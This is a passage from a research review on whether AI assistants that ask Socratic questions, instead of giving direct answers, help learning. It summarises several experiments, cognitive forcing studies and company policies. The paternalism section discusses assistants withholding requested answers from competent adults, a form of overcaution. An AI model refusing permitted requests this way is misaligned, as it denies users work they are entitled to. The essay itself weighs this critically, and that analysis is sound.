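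To separate these possibilities, researchers would need a group that read equally long notes about something else. They would also need to test the three parts of the note separately, because a plain count of requests might work as well. The test came straight after practice, so it is unknown whether the benefit lasts.

Maier and colleagues suggest that general-purpose assistants could give such feedback by default. In their example, an assistant tells a student that it has solved five calculus problems of the same type for her in a week, that it has been choosing the hardest step, and that she is getting less practice for her exam. It then offers her some problems on that step. This message may well be better than the ones in the experiment, but it differs from them by mentioning a future test and suggesting what to do, both of which the researchers had forbidden in their notes.

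### Questions about the work itself

Students can also reflect on their own work. In *Directive, Metacognitive or a Blend of Both?*, Alsaiari, Baghaei and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 329 students in a university design and programming course to receive AI feedback as direct suggestions, reflective questions or a mixture of the two. Over a 12-week semester, the students wrote study materials for one another, such as multiple-choice questions, and received the feedback on their drafts.

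The researchers call the reflective questions metacognitive feedback, but these concern the student's draft and not how she worked or used help.

The examples in the table are paraphrased from feedback on a multiple-choice question about CSS media queries, which let a web page adapt to different screens.

| Kind of feedback | Example | Average length of suggestions | Drafts revised | Final quality (out of 5) |
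|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directive | Ask "How do CSS media queries contribute to responsive web design?" instead. | 83 words | 21.1% | 3.62 |
| Reflective | Would someone understand the question without reading the options? | 97 words | 12.1% | 3.72 |
| Hybrid | Mention a specific CSS rule when you explain option D. Do all the wrong options take equal thought to rule out? | 134 words | 27.5% | 3.75 |

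Students who got only reflective questions revised their drafts significantly less often than the others. Those who got hybrid feedback revised most often, but their lead over students who got directive feedback could easily be due to chance. Aysa Fan therefore overstates the result by writing that the hybrid outperformed both. Fan also counts this trial as evidence that the design of AI help affects what people can do unaided, but the trial didn't test students without help.

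A higher revision rate does not necessarily mean more reasoning. The researchers counted any edit as a revision, so a student who pasted in the suggested wording counted as much as one who rethought her question. Directive feedback often contains text to paste, so it could reduce students' own reasoning just as direct answers might. The extra revisions did not detectably improve the finished work, though there may have been little left to improve, since half of the materials in every group scored at least 4.3 out of 5.

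Alsaiari and colleagues suggest that some students with reflective feedback thought carefully and decided to leave their drafts alone, noting that these students did not spend significantly less time than the others between getting feedback and submitting. But the typical time was only about a minute, during which a student had to read a summary, a list of strengths and nearly 100 words of questions. Some students may have reflected quickly and correctly decided that their work was fine, but it seems more likely that many skimmed the questions and moved on.

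### Why a reflective question can fail a beginner

To act on the reflective question in the table, a student has to know that a good multiple-choice question should make sense without its options, see that hers doesn't, and think of a better wording. With the directive comment, she doesn't have to do any of this. A student who has never written a multiple-choice question may also think hers is clear, because she knows what she meant, and then answer "yes" and submit it.

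Alsaiari and colleagues explain this difficulty using cognitive load theory, which holds that people can keep only a little in mind at once. A beginner who is still working out how media queries behave has little attention left for judging her own draft. Fan concludes that an assistant can leave a learner too much of the work as well as too little. Bjork similarly holds that generating something helps only learners who know enough to succeed.

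A good hybrid prompt would show a beginner where to look and let her work out what is wrong. "Are you sure about your method?" would barely help a student who subtracted numerators and denominators separately, because she was using the only method she knew. "Look at the subtraction again. Are eighths and halves the same size?" gives her something to reason about. The hybrid feedback in the trial was cruder, mostly putting instructions and questions side by side.

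The notes in the fractions experiment gave no directions either, yet they seem to have changed what people did. The difference may be that people could act on the notes on the next problem by asking for fewer complete answers, which takes no knowledge of fractions. To improve a multiple-choice question, they have to know what is wrong with it.

Notes about AI use may still be unsafe for some beginners. Someone who can't start a problem and stops asking for help will be stuck. People who felt less confident with fractions asked for complete answers more often. Maier and colleagues found no sign that the notes worked less well for them, but such differences are hard to detect in an experiment of this size.

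A prompt to reflect can take as little as one click to answer. In *How Adding Metacognitive Requirements in Support of AI Feedback in Practice Exams* (2025), students rated their confidence when they first answered each question and later reviewed AI feedback. How they used the feedback depended on how confident they had been and whether they were right. A student who was sure of a wrong answer learns something about her judgement as well as about the subject. Some students found the feedback too dense to read comfortably in its small window. Hybrid feedback could have the same problem, since it tends to be long.

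### Choosing which comments to act on

Alsaiari, Lodge and colleagues (2026) tried a different way of connecting reflection to action in *Making AI-Generated Feedback Matter*, a much larger study on the same platform. Students saw a list of AI suggestions, chose the ones they thought worth pursuing, and could then discuss those with an assistant. They could also skip these steps and submit. The researchers compared this version with two that the platform had used in earlier semesters, across 13,037 students and 70 course offerings.

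| Semester | What students got | Estimated share of drafts edited after AI support | Estimated quality (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First of 2025 | A list of strengths and suggestions | 14.1% | 4.19 |
| Second of 2025 | An optional chat, with no automatic comments | 0.1% | 4.24 |
| First of 2026 | Suggestions to choose from, then a chat about the chosen ones | 26.2% | 4.33 |

Students opened the optional chat for about 1% of drafts and went on to edit only 32 of 15,548. As with Khanmigo, students may rarely use a helper if they have to ask for it. When the platform presented suggestions, students selected at least one for 63% of drafts, although most of them still didn't edit anything afterwards.

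The comparison between the first and last versions is less reliable than the size of the study suggests. The researchers did not assign students at random, and the last version used a newer language model. For the plain list, they counted an edit only if it was the student's next step, but for the newer version they counted any later edit. This difference may explain part of the rise from 14% to 26%.

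The quality scores show how much semesters can differ for other reasons. Work was slightly better in the semester with the optional chat than in the one before it, but almost nobody used the chat, so it can't have caused the difference. The further rise in 2026 was only somewhat larger, so it may not be due to the new version either.

### When discussion becomes revision

Choosing a suggestion takes a little reflection, but essay writers need to reflect for longer and then use what they have realised to improve their text. *Thinking Is Not Writing* (Favero, Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of more than 14,000 school students in which about half made no revisions after getting AI feedback.

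They built a chatbot, MAIKE, to connect the two steps. A student first writes an essay alone and submits it. The system labels each part of the argument, for example as a claim or a reason, and flags the weak parts. It then generates eight questions about the weaknesses and picks one to start with. The student discusses this question in "Think" mode and plans her revisions in "Write" mode, but she has to write the new text herself. When she resubmits, the system compares the two versions and looks for new weaknesses.

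In the researchers' invented example, a student has written that getting the right answer means we have learned. MAIKE asks how a right answer shows learning. She realises she might only have copied the answer, and says that real learning would let her explain it and solve a similar problem without AI. In Write mode, she decides to replace her sentence with this distinction between copying and learning. The question works as a hybrid prompt because it directs her to a weak sentence without saying what is wrong with it. MAIKE moves from reflection to a planned change after each question, whereas DesignMentor left reflection to the end of the session.

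Favero and colleagues tested MAIKE with 65 students at four Swiss secondary schools. The students wrote about whether using AI changes what it means to learn, and then had about an hour to revise with a chatbot. The researchers randomly gave some of them MAIKE and the others a general educational chatbot with the same language model, screen and two modes. Both chatbots had instructions not to write any of the essay, but only MAIKE diagnosed the argument and prepared questions. The experiment therefore can't show how either chatbot compares with one that gives answers.

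A researcher sorted the students' messages without knowing which chatbot each student had used. With MAIKE, 56% of messages were about the ideas in the essay, compared with 44% for the other chatbot, whose users wrote more about wording and other surface matters. The difference was no longer significant when the researchers compared each student's average and corrected for testing several outcomes (p = 0.087). MAIKE's users also returned to the conversation more often after editing, whereas the other students usually moved on.

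MAIKE users' essays did not improve more than those of the other chatbot's users. Two teachers scored the first and last versions without knowing who had written them, and essays improved for 12 of 30 MAIKE users and 13 of 32 users of the other chatbot. Three essays got worse with the other chatbot and none with MAIKE, but a difference this small could easily be due to chance. The scores are also rough, since the teachers' agreement was only fair to good on three of the five scales, and the researchers dropped the other two because the teachers agreed no more often than chance would predict.

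The researchers also found that MAIKE users who more often followed a discussion of ideas with a substantial edit tended to improve more, with a correlation of 0.49 on a scale from −1 to 1. For users of the other chatbot, the same correlation was slightly negative (−0.14). Among MAIKE users, neither the number of messages about ideas nor the number of substantial edits was related to better scores.

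This fits the idea that reflection helps when it leads to a change in the work. Discussing assumptions does little for an essay if the student then corrects only the spelling, and rewriting paragraphs without thinking about them may make them worse. MAIKE's questions may have strengthened the link between reflection and revision by focusing the discussion on a weak passage, making the next edit more likely to fix a problem.

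But the researchers examined 13 habits in a small group, and only two differed clearly between the chatbots, which could be due to chance. They also counted an edit as following a discussion even if it concerned a different part of the essay, so the writers may not have used the ideas they discussed. Stronger writers may simply be better at both discussing ideas and using them.

Students rated the two chatbots about equally, even though MAIKE took about 18 seconds to reply, compared with 4 for the other chatbot. This mildly supports premise 5. The study didn't test premise 4, because the students did not write another essay without a chatbot. We therefore don't know whether MAIKE's users had begun to ask such questions of their own arguments.

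## When direct answers serve users better

Premise 5 is that users will accept an assistant that asks them questions. The evidence so far is mixed. Designers mostly preferred DesignMentor until they were evaluating a design they had already developed, and pupils mostly ignored Khanmigo. People who reject such an assistant may be avoiding effort they would later be glad they had made, but they may also have good reasons to want a direct answer.

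### People who only want the result

If a landlord needs a letter translated into Polish by this evening, asking her how she would begin the first sentence only wastes her time. Translating it for her displaces no reasoning under the earlier definition, because she would not have done it herself and doesn't want to learn Polish. People have always relied on others for work they don't care to master, and an assistant that turned every request into a lesson would be useless for most of that work.

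The best reply is that she still needs the translation to be right, and people who haven't thought about a problem find it harder to notice a mistake. Medicine and aviation have long used routines to guard against this, such as checklists, or making a doctor name an alternative before accepting a diagnosis. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces cognitive forcing functions to these routines. These features interrupt a quick judgement to make the person think analytically.

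Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested cognitive forcing with AI advice. They analysed data from 199 people who looked at pictures of meals and tried to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one that had less. A simulated AI recognised the right ingredient in 75% of the meals. In some versions, its suggestion and explanation appeared immediately, while in the forcing versions people had to make their own decision before seeing the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or click to see it.

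| | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the right ingredient to remove, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Chose it when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Complexity of the system (out of 5) | 3.19 | 2.64 | 2.95 |

Forcing made people much better at catching the AI's errors, though they still did worse on meals the AI got wrong than people without AI. But it didn't improve overall accuracy. Judging from the averages, forcing raised accuracy by 19 percentage points when the AI was wrong and lowered it by about 5 when the AI was right, presumably because people sometimes rejected good advice.

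Whether forcing users to think is worthwhile therefore depends on how often the AI is wrong and how much harm its errors do. If people reacted the same way to an AI that was right 99% of the time, forcing would make their results worse on average. It could still be worthwhile for a drug dose, where one error can outweigh many small gains from direct answers. Users' preferences are a poor guide here, since the people who liked and trusted the system more tended to do worse when it was wrong.

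Questions are also a poor substitute for facts the user doesn't have. Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues (2026), in *It Matters How You Say It*, had 98 people judge whether 40 claims were true, with optional advice in one of eight rhetorical styles. For the claim that Phil Knight founded the sportswear company ASICS, the Socratic advice was "How are Nike and ASICS connected?", which is no help to someone who doesn't know that Knight co-founded Nike.

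With all styles combined, advice raised accuracy from 56% to 72%. Socratic questions produced no detectable improvement, although people became more confident after reading them. The questions also took about 18 seconds longer per claim than a plain statement of the key evidence. Step-by-step explanations raised accuracy by about 22 percentage points. For the claim that the Great Wall of China is made of reinforced concrete, the explanation started with the weapons of the time, then covered the strength the wall needed and the materials that followed from that.

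These comparisons are rough. Each style came with its own five claims, so some styles may have had easier ones. Most of the claims were false, so any advice that made people suspicious would have seemed to help. Sabouri and colleagues also contradict themselves about whether plain evidence or step-by-step explanation helped most.

Questions probably did poorly because the task required facts that people can't work out by reasoning, such as who founded ASICS. They did better in Danry and colleagues' experiment, where people only had to judge an argument's logic.

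### Beginners and worked examples

Some people who want to learn a skill would learn more from seeing a complete solution. In 1985, Sweller and Cooper found that students who studied worked algebra examples later solved similar problems faster and with fewer errors than students who practised by solving problems. The usual explanation is again cognitive load, since searching for a step that might work uses up a beginner's attention.

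This worked-example effect fades as people learn. Kalyuga and colleagues found in 2001 that apprentices in mechanical trades at first learned more from worked examples, but learned more from solving problems once they had more experience. Psychologists call this the expertise reversal effect. A student may need to see how to subtract fractions with different denominators at first, but gains little from reading another example after doing it twenty times.

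But unlike a worked example, a chatbot's direct answer usually solves the problem the student was supposed to practise on. Sweller and Cooper's students studied one solved problem and then had to solve a similar one. A student who pastes her homework into a chatbot can hand in the solution without trying anything herself. An assistant could keep the benefit of the example by solving (5/6 − 1/3) × 3/4 and leaving (7/8 − 1/2) × 5/6 for her to do.

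The classic studies also compared examples with solving problems unaided, whereas a good Socratic tutor gives a lot of guidance. Tran and colleagues found that slower, Socratic-style conversations produced larger learning gains, particularly for students who started out knowing less. More advanced students benefited at first from a faster pace but retained less. This is nearly the opposite of what the worked-example argument predicts, though the pace may have mattered more than the questions.

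In *Guardrails or Roadblocks?* (2026), which describes Tran's results, Eastwood, Denny and colleagues compared AI assistants that asked questions with ones that gave brief explanations in an introductory Python course. They randomly assigned students to one of four assistants based on GPT-4o and analysed data from 132 students who finished three short programming tasks. Two assistants gave direct explanations and two only asked questions. One of each kind could see the problem and the student's code. None was supposed to write the complete solution.

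Afterwards, students had to explain a bug they had fixed, in which a program looked for values beyond the edge of a grid.

| Assistant | "Helped me complete the tasks" (out of 5) | Messages per problem | Explained the bug fully |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct, could see the student's work | 4.27 | 4.1 | 67% |
| Direct, could not see it | 4.16 | 4.7 | 61% |
| Socratic, could see it | 3.53 | 5.1 | 48% |
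| Socratic, could not see it | 4.12 | 11.1 | 50% |

The differences in how well students explained the bug could be due to chance, and the researchers asked about only one bug, immediately after the tasks. But the study found no sign that questions improved understanding. For students near the end of a first course, a short explanation may leave them enough reasoning to do, because they still have to turn it into working code.

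### What the questions cost

Answering an assistant's questions takes time, and Chen and Gero (2026) measured how much in *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots*. They made six versions of a chatbot, each of which added some friction to every exchange. Each of 24 people wrote eight short paragraphs on topics such as nuclear power: one with each version, one with ordinary ChatGPT and one alone.

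| Condition | Feeling that the writing was one's own (out of 5) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary ChatGPT | 2.0 |
| The user holds down four keys to see the reply | 3.0 |
| The user drafts an answer before the chatbot replies | 3.0 |
| The reply disappears every 15 seconds | 3.2 |
| Each reply is one sentence long | 3.4 |
| Prompts need at least 20 words, and replies are about half as long as the prompt | 3.9 |
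| The chatbot only asks Socratic questions | 4.3 |
| Writing alone | 4.7 |

All six modifications to ChatGPT increased users' workload. Writing a paragraph took about three minutes with ordinary ChatGPT and about six with the Socratic version. On average, every modified chatbot also took longer than writing alone, so someone who just needed 50 words on nuclear power would have been better off without one.

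The extra effort helped memory somewhat. When participants later tried to reproduce their paragraphs, they scored 0.38 out of 1 for those written with ChatGPT and about 0.78 for those written with the Socratic version. They scored 0.88 for those written alone, so the questions prevented most, but not all, of the memory loss from using a chatbot. The questions may also have led to better arguments, but nobody graded the paragraphs.

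The version in which people drafted an answer first is the closest to a prompt to articulate, and it was the only one that did not significantly improve recall. Chen and Gero suggest that the chatbot still gave people fairly complete prose to adopt after they had contributed an idea. If so, asking for users' reasons and then writing everything for them may not achieve much, which is a problem for premise 3.

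Timing also mattered. One participant found the Socratic questions helpful for deciding what to think about. Another had already decided what to argue and wanted "information or things to back up my thoughts", so more questions only got in the way.

Some participants got around the 20-word minimum. One typed strings of repeated letters and another pasted in the chatbot's earlier replies, which took extra work but no extra reasoning.

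Users can also turn to another chatbot if an assistant doesn't answer directly. In Eastwood and colleagues' trial, 7 of the 30 students (23%) with the Socratic assistant that could see their work also used another chatbot, compared with 9% to 15% of the other groups. That difference could be due to chance, but most of the students who used another chatbot complained of inadequate guidance, and one called the assistant "super rigid".

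Lixiang Yan, an education researcher at Tsinghua University, saw something similar in his own course. *AI会削弱学生批判性思维？* ("Will AI weaken students' critical thinking?"; Zhang, 2026) recounts, from a feature in *Nature*, that some of his students avoided AI tools that kept asking them to explain their reasoning and compare answers. These tools took longer, and the students preferred ChatGPT because it just gave them the answer. This is one teacher's observation, but it describes the behaviour that would defeat premise 5.

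Other students stay and steer the conversation. In *Rethinking Scaffolding in LLM Tutors*, Neagu, Wong and colleagues (2026) used a language model to score how far students followed the tutor's guidance in more than 9,000 chats, from −1 (the student sets the direction) to 1 (the student follows the tutor). Averages ranged from 0.59 to 0.80 in the datasets that researchers use to develop and test tutors, where many of the students are simulated. The averages were only 0.30 and 0.36 for two chatbots that guided real university students. In one chat, the tutor kept giving hints until the student demanded the answer, then gave it.

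Students can refuse to answer a chatbot's question without social consequences, because there is no human tutor to disappoint. If they persist, they can also get the chatbot to give them the solution. *Do Hackers Dream of Electric Teachers?* (2026) examined the last reply in 379 conversations between cybersecurity students and a Socratic AI tutor, and found that 14.5% of these replies gave away the solution.

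Neagu and colleagues argue that ignoring a tutor's guidance is not always harmful. A student who has been stuck for hours may just need the answer, and one who changes the subject may know better than the tutor what she doesn't understand. The paper's score can't distinguish these students from those avoiding work, because it measures whether students follow the tutor, not whether they learn.

The extra time that questions take is not wasted if the user gains something from the work. A student who spends three more minutes on a paragraph may have spent them well if they can later explain its argument. Users may also get used to being asked questions. *SocraticAI* (Sunil and Thakkar, 2025) describes a programming tutor that requires well-formed questions and reflection, and limits daily use. Within two to three weeks, students went from making vague requests to breaking problems down, and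 over 75% wrote substantive reflections. But the tutor required both, so students may have learned mainly to meet its requirements.

### Is it paternalistic to withhold an answer?

Paternalism means interfering with people's choices for their own good. An assistant does this when an accountant asks for a spreadsheet formula and it withholds the formula, asking her to work it out because the practice would do her good. A librarian who treated her this way would seem insufferable, even with good intentions. The accountant has judged that her time is better spent on something else, and the assistant's designers have overruled her, though they know much less than she does about her deadline, her plans and what she has already tried.

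This objection is strong when a competent adult clearly asks for an answer and can't get one. It is weaker when she can get it by asking again, because she loses only a few seconds. Every assistant needs a default, and answering by default also influences what people do. People also sometimes want others to hold them to a plan. A student who tells her assistant on Monday not to solve her exercises may be annoyed on Thursday when it asks a question instead of answering, but it is following her own instruction.

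The objection that people may not know what they are giving up is harder to answer. The Turkish students who had practised with AI overestimated how much they had learned. Zhang also mentions a 2026 survey of more than 8,000 higher-education students, in which about 20% of those who used AI said they now found it harder to solve problems without it. If people choose direct answers because they misjudge what they lose, giving them the answer doesn't fully respect their aims.

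But that is a reason to tell users about the downside, which an assistant can do without withholding anything. The notes in Maier and colleagues' experiment worked this way. Openness about methods also matters. Sabouri and colleagues deliberately made some of their advice misleading, and they warn against using such methods on people who have not agreed to them. They suggest openly offering Socratic questions as a "reflection mode" that people can choose.

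Withholding direct answers is easier to justify in education, because children are not competent adults and university students who enrol in a course accept that the teacher will set exercises and restrict some kinds of help. A teacher who gives the class a Socratic tutor is no more paternalistic than one who sets a closed-book exam. But this doesn't justify withholding direct answers from the same students when they ask about their tax returns.

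The developers' own policies lean towards user autonomy. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes OpenAI's formal framework for how its models behave. OpenAI wants its models to help users "make their own best decisions", which includes working out users' goals and giving critical feedback when appropriate. Users and developers can override most of the guidelines, so a teacher can ask for a tutor that withholds answers, and an accountant can still ask for direct answers.

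Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) says that relying on Claude can be acceptable for some tasks, depending on what the person intends and whether they would endorse the reliance on reflection. For example, someone who asks for code may want to learn programming or may just want the code. The earlier definition of displaced reasoning similarly depends on the user's aims.

Anthropic uses the constitution at several stages of training, including to produce training data. But neither company's principles determine how an assistant should respond when asked only for the value of (7/8 − 1/2) × 5/6, a request that could come from a pupil or a carpenter.

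### Four possible policies

| Policy | Works best for | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Answer by default | People who want the result, and beginners who study the solution | Learners can skip the practice they need |
| Question by default | Learners who know enough to reply and have a reason to stay | Wastes other people's time and drives some of them away |
| A mode the user switches on | People who know they want to learn and will stick to it | Those who need it most may never use it |
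| Adapt to the user's aim and expertise | Potentially everyone | The assistant may misjudge both |

Neither fixed default suits everyone, even among students. *Examining Variation in How Guided AI Tutors Resolve Student Impasses* (2026) cites surveys of college students in science and engineering in which 54% used AI to support their own reasoning and 46% used it as a shortcut to answers. Questioning by default makes the most sense in a course, where the purpose is clear and a teacher can give students a reason to keep going.

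The main AI companies have made their learning modes optional. OpenAI introduced study mode in ChatGPT in July 2025, Google offers Guided Learning in Gemini, and Anthropic offers a learning mode in Claude. These modes largely avoid the charge of paternalism because users choose them and can leave at any time.

The freedom to turn study modes on and off is also a weakness, because a student can turn one off at the first difficult problem. None of the companies seems to have published figures on how often people use these modes, or on whether those who do perform better unaided. The low use of Khanmigo and other optional tutors is not encouraging, although people who seek out a study mode are probably more motivated than pupils whose school gave them a tutor.

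When Chen and Gero asked participants to design their own chatbot, many described one that could switch between reflective questions and direct help, or that let them turn friction on and off. One participant wanted questions while developing ideas but specific examples on request. Another found Socratic questions useful for studying but wanted them to be optional for writing.

To adapt well, an assistant has to know what the user is trying to do and how much she already knows. Human tutors can pick up some of this as they go, like the supervisors in *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* who stepped in when LearnLM's questions frustrated pupils. Tio and colleagues found that language models are worse at judging what a learner knows. An assistant that guesses wrong may lecture an expert or give a beginner an answer she can't check.

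The assistant can find out the user's aim more easily, because it can ask. "Do you want to learn how to do this, or do you just need the result?" takes a few seconds to answer, and the assistant could remember the reply for the rest of the project. The landlord would get her translation, and the student could get a worked example of a similar problem. Some students with an exam the next day would still say they only needed the result. None of the experiments described here has tested how many would, or whether asking once would change what they learned.
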